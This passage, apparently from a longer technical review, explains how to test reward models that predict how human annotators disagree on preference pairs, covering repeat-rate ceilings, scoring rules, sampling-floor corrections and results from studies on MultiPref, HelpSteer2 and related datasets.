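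Comparing how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other is a better test of both positions. For a given preference pair, let q be the probability that a particular person chooses A. If q varies between people and each judgment is independent, then

repeat rate − agreement between two people = 2 · Var(q)

The difference is zero if every annotator chooses by coin toss, and reaches its maximum of 50 points if two equal camps always choose opposite responses. It therefore measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators rather than from variation in each annotator's own choices. Those lasting differences still include habits and different readings of the prompt, so a tester would also need to ask some annotators for their reasons. Current preference datasets typically lack planned repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest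 that repeating even 5% of items would provide partial information at modest cost.

### The ceiling on per-person accuracy

Repeat ratings also show how accurate a per-annotator reward model could possibly be. Assume that a person has a fixed preference on every pair but chooses the response they prefer only with probability a, and that their slips are independent. They repeat a choice if they choose correctly both times or slip both times, so the repeat rate is

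r = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If r = 0.8, then a is about 0.89. A model that predicted the person's preferences perfectly would match only about 89% of the recorded choices, because the other 11% are the person's mistakes.

This assumes that the person is equally reliable on every pair. They might instead be certain about 60% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would again repeat 80% of their choices (60% plus half of 40%), but the best possible accuracy would be only 80%. These two cases are the extremes, so in any mixture of them the best possible accuracy lies between r and the value from the formula.

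| Repeat rate | Ceiling if some pairs are certain and the rest are coin tosses | Ceiling if all pairs are equally reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If people remember their first answer, they will repeat it more often and the estimated ceiling will be too high.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives one measurement of how often people repeat their choices between language models' responses. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they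 had called it slightly better.

A repeat rate of 68% puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 68% and 80%. The sample is small, and participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so a forced choice would probably have given a higher rate. The paper's own reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, 27 points short of 100%. With a repeat rate of 74%, the ceiling for those preferences would be between 74% and 85%, so the annotators' inconsistency could account for at least half of that gap.

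Inconsistency also distorts vote shares, adding to the error from having only a few raters per item. If four people all prefer A, and each chooses it with probability 0.89, they vote unanimously on only about 62% of such pairs. The other 38% look like disagreements even though all four prefer A. MultiPref has a similar share of diverging pairs, but its definition is stricter because it also requires more than a slight preference. Most of these accidental splits are three to one, and only about 6% of all pairs split two to two, so an even split is better evidence of real disagreement. A distributional reward model that predicts the accidental splits is accurate about the data, but a policy that matched them would sometimes give users an answer that none of the four annotators prefers.

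## Scoring a predicted distribution against a handful of votes

Suppose a reward model predicts that 60% of people would prefer response A to response B, and four annotators then vote three to one for A. The prediction is 15 percentage points below the recorded share. A tester needs to measure that gap and estimate how much of it comes from asking only four people. In the formulas below, q is the share the model predicts for A, p is the true share in the population, and v is the share among the n people who voted.

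### Measuring the gap between two shares

The simplest measure is the squared error, (q − v)². Halpern and colleagues build their definition of pairwise calibration on it. An ensemble of reward functions is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(q − p)²] ≤ ε

where q is the weighted share of functions that rank A above B, and the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses sampled from the starting model. The same formula can score any model that predicts a vote share, but it ignores the direction of a miss. If 70% of people prefer A, predictions of 50% and 90% both score 0.04, although the first overstates the disagreement and the second understates it.

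In machine learning, "calibration" usually means something weaker. A model is calibrated in this sense if, across all the items for which it predicts 60%, the outcome occurs 60% of the time. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection of half dogs and half cats, which is calibrated but useless. The same is true of a reward model that predicts 0.5 for every preference pair, as long as the two responses come in random order. Pairwise calibration rules this out because it requires the predicted share to match the annotators' share on each pair. Kumar and colleagues also found that the usual way of measuring the weaker property, which sorts predictions into bins and compares averages, misses errors that cancel within a bin. One image classifier's error appeared to be 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer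 bins showed that it was at least twice that.

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for predicted probabilities, and many papers report it as a test score too:

−[v · ln q + (1 − v) · ln(1 − q)]

The LeWiDi competition on learning from disagreement used cross-entropy in earlier editions but dropped it in 2025. Leonardelli and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Rizzi and colleagues, which found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that simpler distances work better for binary labels. Xu and Jurgens summarize the complaint as cross-entropy being asymmetric and penalizing predictions unfairly.

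Cross-entropy, where lower is better, has three problems as a score for predicted votes. It can rank a mediocre prediction above a perfect one, since predicting 70% on a unanimous pair scores 0.36 while a perfect prediction on an evenly split pair scores 0.69. It also scores the same 40-point error differently depending on direction, giving 1.20 for predicting 90% when the vote is 50%, but only 0.69 for predicting 50% when the vote is 90%. Finally, the score is infinite if a model predicts 100% and one person dissents. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts the score that a perfect match would get, which solves the first problem but not the other two.

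For the two datasets with unordered labels, LeWiDi-2025 switched to the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all the labels. With two options it comes to

2 · |q − v|

The Manhattan distance is symmetric, never exceeds 2, and is easy to read. With few raters, however, it can favour models that understate disagreement, which is the failure a tester most wants to catch. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and four of them vote. A model that correctly predicts 90% will differ from the observed share by 0.13 on average, while a model that predicts unanimity for A will differ by only 0.10. This happens because the most common result is four votes to none, and an absolute difference rewards predicting the median result instead of the mean. Squared error and cross-entropy are proper scoring rules, meaning that no prediction does better on average than the true share. For datasets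 with three to five raters per item, squared error is the safer choice.

### Ordered ratings

Both squared error and the Manhattan distance treat ratings as unrelated categories, so predicting a four when everybody gave a five is as bad as predicting a one. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one:

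Σ_k |F_q(k) − F_v(k)|

Here F_q(k) and F_v(k) are the predicted and observed shares of ratings at or below level k. Leonardelli and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets. In one sarcasm item, somebody answers a friend's "hi!" with "hi", and four observers rated the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. One model might predict that everybody gives a 2, and another that half give a 1 and half give a 6. The second model has the lower Manhattan distance (1.0 against 1.5) because it got the share of ones right, but the first has the lower Wasserstein distance (0.75 against 1.75) because nobody rated the reply above 3, far from the second model's predicted 6s.

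The Wasserstein distance can give the same score to an error about the centre and an error about the spread. If half the annotators give a response a one and half give it a five, a model that predicts all threes scores 2, and so does a model that predicts all fives, even though the first model's average is correct and the second's is two points too high. Because the distance uses absolute differences, it also rewards predicting the median result when there are few raters. Squaring the differences before adding them gives the ranked probability score, which is a proper scoring rule and still takes the order of the ratings into account.

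### Ranking items by how much they divide people

A developer who wants to send divisive prompts to human reviewers needs to know which items divide people most, and may not care about the exact shares. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, measure this with the correlation between predicted and observed variance:

Corr(q(1 − q), v(1 − v))

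The variance is largest at an even split and zero when everyone agrees. The correlation between the predicted and true variances doesn't depend on the overall size of the predictions, so a model can get a perfect score and still be badly wrong about the amount of disagreement. In an example from Ni and colleagues, 40% of people choose A on one item and 50% on another, but the model predicts 10% and 20%. The correlation is 1 because the model correctly predicts that the second item is more divisive. With only two items a correlation can only be 1 or −1, but a model that predicted a third of the true variance on each of a thousand items would also score 1. The variance also doesn't show which side is ahead, because shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance.

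A small distance doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. If two items have true shares of 0.33 and 0.40, a model that predicts 0.40 and 0.33 is off by only 0.07 on each, but it ranks them in the wrong order. A model that predicts 0.15 and 0.40 has a larger average error, 0.09, and ranks them correctly.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows that trained models can have one of the two abilities without the other. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 judgments of whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained some models on the majority label, some on all 100 judgments and some on smoothed labels, which take the same amount of probability from the majority label on every item and spread it evenly over all three labels.

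| Training labels | KL divergence (lower is better) | Correlation of predicted and human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Majority label, 20% smoothed | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| All 100 judgments | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Entropy, like variance, is higher when opinion is more divided. Smoothing achieved more than half of the possible improvement in distance, without more annotation, because it made the model less confident about everything. It didn't help the model recognize which items divide people. If a paper reports only a distance, readers can't tell whether a model has become less confident overall or better at recognizing those items.

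The other common ranking measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The tester first labels each item as divisive or not, for example by whether it meets the definition of diverging preferences. If s is the model's predicted disagreement, then

AUROC = P(s_divisive > s_other) + ½ · P(s_divisive = s_other)

for a randomly chosen divisive item and a randomly chosen other item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score depends on where the tester draws the line, and it doesn't distinguish a narrow split from a wide one on the same side of that line.

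Having few votes lowers the best score a model can get on both ranking measures. Suppose half of all pairs truly split 50 to 50 and half split 90 to 10, and the tester asks four people about each pair and labels it divisive unless all four agree. About one in eight of the evenly split pairs will get a unanimous vote by chance, and about a third of the lopsided pairs will get a dissenter. A model that predicts every true share exactly would then have an AUROC of only 0.78. Kohli found a similar limit in real data. Entropy calculated from three people's labels correlated at 0.44 with entropy calculated from all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten people and 0.85 with twenty. A correlation of 0.4 on a dataset with three raters could therefore be close to the best possible result.

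### The sampling floor

For squared error, the effect of having few votes has an exact formula. If n people vote independently and each chooses A with probability p, the observed share v has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. Write the model's miss as (q − p) + (p − v), then square it and take the average. The cross term disappears because p − v averages zero, which leaves

E[(q − v)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

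The first term is the model's real error, and the second is the sampling floor, the error that even a perfect model would show. With four raters and an evenly split population, this floor is 0.25/4 = 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 percentage points.

| True share | 4 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0250 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6 | 0.0600 | 0.0240 | 0.0024 |
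| 0.8 | 0.0400 | 0.0160 | 0.0016 |
| 0.9 | 0.0225 | 0.0090 | 0.0009 |

Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for ensembles. They point out that the floor is the same for every model tested on the same data, so the model with the lowest expected score is still the best one. But the floor shrinks the relative differences between models. If one model's real error is 0.01 and another's is 0.02, a floor of 0.05 raises their expected scores to 0.06 and 0.07. The first model has half the error of the second, but its score is only 14% lower. Raw scores from datasets with different numbers of raters aren't comparable.

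The tester doesn't know p, but can estimate the floor from the votes. The average of v(1 − v) is p(1 − p) · (n − 1)/n, so v(1 − v)/(n − 1) is on average exactly the floor. Subtracting it gives an unbiased estimate of the real error:

(q − v)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1)

In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) derived this correction for medical images labelled by several doctors, and described the uncorrected error as severely biased. Their version adds up the error over all the possible labels, so for a two-way choice it is twice as large. They tested it on artificial data with a predictor that output the true probabilities, and the correction removed most of the false error even with only two votes per item. It can't work with one vote per item, because a single vote contains no information about how much votes vary.

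Suppose the population is evenly split on each of sixteen pairs, four raters vote on each pair, and each possible vote count occurs exactly as often as expected by chance. One model correctly predicts 0.5 for every pair. Another predicts 0.8 for every pair, so its squared error against the population's split is 0.3² = 0.09.

| Votes for A | Number of pairs | Predicts 0.5: raw | Predicts 0.5: corrected | Predicts 0.8: raw | Predicts 0.8: corrected |
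|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 1 of 4 | 4 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.303 | 0.240 |
| 2 of 4 | 6 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.090 | 0.007 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.003 | −0.060 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Average | | 0.063 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.090 |

Both averages are exactly right, but the individual values make no sense as errors, so only the average over many pairs is meaningful. The perfect model gets −0.083 on six pairs and 0.25 on two others, and the wrong model gets a negative error wherever three people happened to choose A. Replacing the negative values with zero would bring back half of the bias, giving the perfect model an average error of 0.031.

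The observed variance v(1 − v), which the ranking measures use, needs a similar adjustment. It understates the true variance by a quarter on average with four raters, and by a third with three. In a dataset such as HelpSteer2, where the number of raters differs between items, a tester should multiply the observed variance by n/(n − 1) before calculating a correlation.

KL divergence also has a floor, but it is harder to correct for. When Kohli trained models on the votes of 80 people and scored them against the votes of the other 20, the divergence was 0.171, compared with 0.136 in the main test against all 100. Using 20 votes instead of 100 would by itself raise the divergence by up to about 0.04, so the models were probably no worse at predicting the votes of people they weren't trained on.

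The correction assumes that the voters are independent draws from one population, which may not be true of MultiPref's two crowdworkers and two experts. If every crowdworker preferred A and every expert preferred B, the vote would always be two to two. There would be no sampling error, but the formula would still subtract 0.083. Estimating the floor separately within each group avoids this.

Selecting items by their votes can also bias the test. Ni and colleagues score models on items where at least two people disagreed with the majority and the minority made up at least a third of the votes, reasoning that two dissenters are less likely than one to be a mistake. But if five people vote on each item and the true split is 80 to 20, about 26% of items will pass this filter by chance. All of them will show a minority of 40%, so a model that correctly predicts 20% will seem to understate disagreement.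 If the dataset has enough raters, the tester can use half of each item's votes to select items and the other half to score the model.

When a model predicts the share of votes for A by drawing ten random rewards and counting how many favour A, sampling error adds as much as 0.025 to the squared error. Ferro shows that, in forecasting, the usual squared-error and ranked probability scores are unfair to finite samples like these, and gives adjusted versions that are fair. A fixed weighted ensemble, like that of Halpern and colleagues, doesn't need the adjustment because its predicted share is calculated exactly rather than sampled.

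### The floor for a single reward function

Halpern and colleagues compare their ensembles with a different floor, the lowest error that a single deterministic reward function could reach. They count such a function as one vote, so that the response with the higher reward gets a predicted share of 100%. The best it can do is side with the majority every time, which leaves an error of

min(p², (1 − p)²)

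on each pair. This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.16 for a 60 to 40 split and 0.01 for a 90 to 10 split. An ensemble can do better because it can put 60% of its weight on one side.

Counting a reward function as a single vote makes sense for questions about policies, because a strongly optimized policy nearly always gives the response with the higher reward. As a benchmark for predicting votes, however, the floor is easy to beat. Predicting 0.5 for every pair, without reading any of them, has an error of only 0.01 on a 60 to 40 split. For a pair whose majority share is m, the floor exceeds the error of this constant prediction by

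(1 − m)² − (m − 0.5)² = 0.75 − m

So on any dataset where the average majority share is below 75%, a model that has learned nothing beats the floor. Halpern and colleagues report averages of 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2, 76% for PersonalLLM and 84% for the Reddit summaries. By these figures the constant prediction wins on the first two, though only just on HelpSteer2. (The MultiPref figure is surprisingly low, since four people tossing coins would average 69%, so it may rest on a different calculation.)

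An ordinary Bradley-Terry model isn't bound by this floor either, because it outputs a probability and can predict 0.6 for a 60 to 40 split. Halpern and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula during training, fitting the first reward function to the vote shares and each later one to the ensemble's remaining error. They count each function as a yes-or-no vote only after training it. To show that an ensemble predicts disagreement better than a single reward model, a tester should compare the ensemble with one Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares and scored on its probabilities.

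### A minimum report

A test of a distributional reward model should report at least one distance measure and one ranking measure. The best distance measure for vote shares is the corrected squared error. For ratings, it is the ranked probability score with the same correction at each level. Either variance correlation or AUROC is adequate for the ranking, provided the tester states exactly how they define a divisive item.

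Both scores need a baseline that makes the same prediction for every item. For ratings, this is the average distribution in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues used this kind of baseline as well as random predictions. For preference pairs, the obvious constant is 0.5, but any reward model that usually picks the majority's favourite should beat it. A harder baseline uses an ordinary reward model to pick the preferred response, then always predicts the same share of votes for it, such as the average majority share in the training data. Like Kohli's smoothed labels, this baseline has the right overall level of uncertainty but no information about which pairs are divisive, so a model that can't beat it hasn't been shown to predict disagreement.

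The report should give the estimated sampling floor next to the raw error so that readers can compare results across datasets. Ranking measures have no simple formula for the best possible score, but a simulation can estimate it. The tester treats the model's predictions as the true shares, randomly draws as many votes for each item as the dataset has, and scores the model against those votes. If the model gets an AUROC of 0.78 on the simulated votes and 0.75 on the real ones, this dataset could detect little further improvement.

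Each score needs an interval that accounts for the choice of both items and raters. For items, the tester can draw prompts at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this a thousand times, keeping all the pairs from one prompt together because they tend to be alike. The raters matter because each MultiPref annotator judged roughly 180 pairs on average, so one person with unusual habits affects many vote shares at once. Drawing raters with replacement would distort the floor correction, because a person drawn twice adds two identical votes, which the correction would count as agreement between two people. It is simpler to divide the raters into ten groups, leave out one group at a time, and calculate the interval from how much the score changes. If the gap between two models is smaller than either source of variation, the test hasn't shown which is better.

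## What distributional reward models achieve on multi-rater preferences

Distributional reward models detect divisive answers better than ordinary reward models do, but so far the improvement is modest. The main experiments are hard to compare because they tested different things. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their models can identify pairs of answers that split annotators, Halpern and colleagues tested how closely an ensemble matches vote shares, and Wang and colleagues compared predicted ratings with people's actual ratings.

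### Picking out divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier version learned only from which response each annotator chose, but this one also uses ties and the strength of each preference. It treats the difference between an annotator's rewards for A and B as normally distributed, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

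σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. Negative differences beyond the tie range count as preferences for B, with the same cut-offs. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators who cast that vote. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares.

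Suppose the two means are equal and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts 28% ties and 14% significant preferences in each direction. If both are 0.25, it predicts 84% ties and almost no significant preferences. Without the graded votes, both would look like an even split.

The correlation ρ is there for responses that resemble each other. People who like one will tend to like the other and call the pair a tie, even if they disagree sharply about how good both are. Without ρ, the model could explain those ties only by making both variances small. Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a factor of 0, 0.5 or 1 that they chose on development data. Nobody knows that share for a new pair, so the tests use only the means and variances. A pair counts as more divisive the lower its value of

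|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ is another number they tuned on development data.

Their other model is a classifier that predicts what share of annotators would give a response each of the five HelpSteer2 ratings. It measures divisiveness by multiplying the predicted shares of ones and fives. A response predicted to get 30% of each scores 0.09, and one predicted to get only threes scores 0.

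Zhang and colleagues trained all these models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Accuracy in the table is how often the model gives the higher reward to the response an annotator chose. AUROC measures how well the model detects pairs where annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
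|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded votes | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way rating classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models detect divisive pairs slightly worse than chance. For these models, a small gap between the two rewards counts as a sign of disagreement, but gaps are also small when annotators agree that two responses are equally good. The ordinary model trained on the combined HelpSteer2 scores had an average gap of 1.34 on sharply divided pairs and only 0.86 on agreed ties, so looking for small gaps would find the ties first.

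An AUROC of 0.615 is better than that, but still low. About 11% of all MultiPref pairs are sharply divided. If the model's scores for divided pairs and for other pairs follow normal curves of equal width, about 20% of the pairs in the tenth it ranks most likely to be divided would be sharply divided. Each pair has only a few votes, which limits the AUROC any model could reach, but Zhang and colleagues don't estimate that limit.

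The test sets are also small. If sharply divided pairs are as common in them as in the full datasets, they would contain about 55 such pairs from MultiPref and 75 from HelpSteer2. The 95% interval around 0.615 would then run from roughly 0.53 to 0.70, so the classifier's lead over the mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2 could be due to chance. The lead of about 0.16 over Bradley-Terry is less likely to be due to chance.

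Stronger baselines might narrow the mean-and-variance model's lead over ordinary reward models. Nemotron, an ordinary 70-billion-parameter reward model, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref. Reversing the rule, so that a large gap between the two responses' rewards counts as a sign of disagreement, would raise this to 0.600. The mean-and-variance model's rule had a tuned parameter, λ, while the ordinary models used a fixed rule. A rule based only on the difference in response length would be another useful baseline, because people often disagree about verbosity.

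These results measure detection of disagreement but not calibration, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how far the predicted vote shares were from the actual ones. During training, they add 0.05 to each predicted share and rescale so that no vote has zero probability. That padding accounts for some dissent by itself, so the learned variances probably understate how much annotators differ.

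Zhang and colleagues also applied the classifier to answers from five leading language models on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts with the most divisive predicted ratings. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and another 8 were underspecified. This suggests the classifier generalizes to new prompts, but these answers had no human votes to check it against. They also don't report how common such cases were further down the ranking.

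Comparisons don't determine the scale of the variances, so Fang and colleagues add labels that record whether a response's value exceeds each of two thresholds. For example, if 84% of valuations lie above 0 and 50% lie above 1, a normal distribution must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Fang and colleagues report better results than their baselines on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. But the threshold labels come from another reward model or an AI judge, which gives each response a single score, so they contain no disagreement between people. A response may therefore get a large variance just because its score is hard to predict from the text.

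### Building an ensemble from its own errors

Halpern and colleagues train their reward functions one at a time. They fit the first by minimizing the squared difference between σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) and the share of annotators who chose A. They then treat the function's output on each pair as a yes-or-no vote, calculate the remaining error, and train the next function on that error. After adding each function, they recalculate all the weights to minimize the ensemble's error on the training data.

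If six people choose A and four choose B, and the first function favours A, the ensemble predicts 100% for A and the remaining error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The second function has to fit this error with σ, which is never negative. If the training data contain each pair in both orders, the best fit is 0.5 plus the remaining error, here 0.1, so the second function learns to favour B. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two functions then match the vote exactly.

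On a pair where everyone chose A, the remaining error is zero and the best fit is 0.5, so the pair doesn't train the second function to favour either response, but the function still has to rank them. If it favours B, the ensemble predicts 60% for a unanimous pair, and later functions have to correct the error.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward functions on each of four datasets, also starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and tested them on held-out prompts. On every dataset, an ensemble of two to four functions had a lower error than the best possible deterministic reward function. The improvement levelled off at around six functions. The paper gives the errors only in a graph.

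A constant prediction of 0.5 also beats the deterministic benchmark on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so beating it is stronger evidence on the other two datasets, PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries. PersonalLLM's votes come from reward models, so the best human evidence for the ensembles comes from the Reddit summaries, the smallest dataset.

Neither the paper nor its appendices compare the ensemble with a single model scored on its probabilities. The comparison would have needed no extra training, because the first function in each ensemble is such a model.

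Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, give an idea of how well a single model can do, though not with human votes. They trained a language model to compare two responses and write down the probability p that a voter would prefer the second. For each training vote, the model receives a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the voter chose the second response and 0 otherwise. If 60% of voters would choose it, the average reward is highest at p = 0.6.

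The evaluation tested two models on 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. The table compares the original model's probabilities, the same probabilities after temperature scaling, and the newly trained model's probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one constant for all pairs. A constant greater than 1 makes every prediction less confident but keeps the predictions in the same order.

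| Model | Original squared error | After temperature scaling | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.116 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.178 | 0.117 | 0.089 |

Temperature scaling alone produced about four fifths of the improvement for Gemma and two thirds for Qwen. Kohli's smoothed labels had a similar effect. Lower confidence may also explain some of the reduction in error from Halpern and colleagues' ensembles, because any mixture of functions that sometimes disagree is less confident than a single yes-or-no vote. The size of that contribution can't be determined without a single-model baseline.

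Li and colleagues also found that 50,000 prompts with one vote each gave lower error than 5,000 prompts with ten votes each (0.076 against 0.097 for Gemma). The two versions used different training methods, so the number of prompts may not fully explain the difference. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cast all the votes while playing randomly chosen personas. The experiment shows that one model can learn the distribution of another model's votes, but human disagreement may be harder to predict.

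### Sampling a distribution with several peaks

Wang and colleagues borrow their method from image generators. An existing 7.5-billion-parameter reward model, with its final scoring layer removed, turns the prompt and response into a vector. A second network, with only 12 million parameters, learns to remove noise from scores. During training it receives a recorded score r₀ mixed with random noise ε:

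r_t = √ᾱ_t · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. The network takes r_t, the noise level and the vector as input and predicts ε. To score a new response, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of ten steps. If similar responses in the training data received mostly very low or very high scores, some starting points will lead to low scores and others to high ones. Wang and colleagues draw 32 scores this way.

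The main version was trained on 569,000 responses scored on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Each training example has one target score per attribute, so the predicted spread may come from similar responses that received different scores for any reason, not only from people disagreeing about the same response. Another version was trained on preference pairs, but every pair gets the same two artificial target scores, so the targets contain no information about how widely ratings vary.

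Wang and colleagues compared the main version's draws with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. Their most informative baseline predicts the same average distribution of ratings for every response. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in the table is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Lower is better on all three measures.

| Measure | Helpfulness: diffusion model | Helpfulness: average distribution | Correctness: diffusion model | Correctness: average distribution |
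|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model beats the baseline on every measure for helpfulness, but only on the Wasserstein distance for correctness. That distance improves whenever a model predicts the centre of the ratings more accurately. A model that predicted each response's average rating well and put the same spread around every average would also beat the baseline, even though it couldn't predict which responses raters disagree about more. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a model.

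The sampling floor also makes these distances look worse than they are. Suppose 5% of people would give a response a 1, 15% a 2, 40% a 3 and 40% a 4, on the dataset's original scale of 0 to 4. If four people rate it, a model that predicts these shares exactly will still have an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.45 from their ratings.

One setting may distort the predicted distributions. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, with and without the information about the response, and Wang and colleagues multiply the difference by seven. A multiplier of one would sample from the distribution the network learned, while larger values exaggerate the influence of the response. They chose seven because it gave the best accuracy on a benchmark that tests whether the model picks the better response. They probably also used seven for the comparison with human ratings, where a lower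 value might have given a closer match.

The more people disagree, the more often the model's output has several peaks. On helpfulness, this happened for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same. However, several peaks are weak evidence that people disagreed about any one response. These figures imply that about 45% of all responses get a prediction with several peaks, and only a third of those have both low and high human ratings, compared with a quarter of all responses.

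A wide distribution can also mean that the model is uncertain about the answer. Wang and colleagues had the model choose the best of several solutions to maths problems, and it was right 50.8% of the time. When they dropped the 30% of problems where the choice was least certain, based on the model's draws, accuracy on the rest was 57.0%. These problems have right answers, so the spread reflects the model's uncertainty and not a difference of opinion.

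Polarized items are also hard for models outside reward modelling. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between predicted and observed variance. Items on which raters took opposing sides were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated how opposed the raters were.

### How far the results can be compared

Models can be compared within one paper because they share test data and a measure. Results from different papers are rarely comparable, even on the same dataset. For example, Zhang and colleagues use HelpSteer2 to find pairs that divide annotators, Halpern and colleagues use it to calculate vote shares, and Wang and colleagues use its ratings of single responses, which don't determine how annotators split on a pair.

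The diffusion model and Zhang and colleagues' classifier can be roughly compared by AUROC. For a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a prediction has several peaks, AUROC is the average of the share of divisive items it flags and the share of other items it does not flag. If a response counts as divisive when its helpfulness ratings are at least two points apart, the diffusion model's AUROC is (0.555 + 0.624) / 2, or 0.59. The classifier reached 0.648 on divided pairs. The tasks differ too much to rank the two models, but both scores are modest. The diffusion model might score higher with a finer measure than the presence of several peaks.

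A tester could apply the same test to all three designs. The mean-and-variance formula and the ensemble both give a vote share directly. For the diffusion model, the tester can estimate it by counting how often a random draw for A exceeds one for B, although this assumes that people's ratings of the two responses are independent.

There is little evidence on how well these models predict disagreement for new kinds of prompts or new raters. Halpern and colleagues keep whole prompts out of training, but none of the three papers holds out a type of prompt, such as requests that raise safety concerns, or a group of raters. MultiPref has only about 200 annotators, so nearly every test vote will come from someone whose other votes were in the training data. HelpSteer2 has about 1,000 annotators, all based in the United States.

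*Whose Gold?* (2026) suggests that reward models may predict new raters' votes poorly. It compares MultiPref's crowdworkers with its experts on pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Both groups ranked six language models in the same order overall, but they still disagreed substantially about individual pairs. A reward model could therefore match the pooled votes well and be wrong about each group. A tester could check this by training on the crowdworkers' votes and scoring the predictions against the experts' votes, but the sampling floor would be twice as high because each pair would have two votes instead of four.

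## Testing predictions for individual annotators

A per-annotator reward model can predict a person's choices fairly well without using any information about that person. If people choose the more detailed answer 65% of the time, a model that picks the more detailed answer for everybody will get about 65% of individual choices right. Testers therefore have to compare the model with a similar one that has no information about the person. They also have to split the training and test data to match how developers will use the model.

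### Splitting the data

The easiest test uses new items judged by annotators whose other judgments are in the training data, so the model can learn separate parameters for each annotator ID. A good score shows that something about these annotators carries over from one prompt to another. It doesn't show that the model would work for anyone else.

A harder test uses new people who each supply a few example ratings. Cai and colleagues call them "unseen users" because the model gets their ratings only at test time. Their training method imitates this by dividing each training person's preference pairs into two parts. It adapts that person's weights on one part, then adjusts the shared starting weights according to how well the adapted model does on the other. A good score on new people shows that the model can adapt to someone from a few examples. The score depends on how many examples each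 person gives, so the tester should report that number.

The hardest test gives the model only a profile of each new person, such as their age, country or stated values. Success would mean developers could personalize a policy for new people without collecting their ratings. Failure would show only that the profile doesn't reveal people's preferences, which might still be stable.

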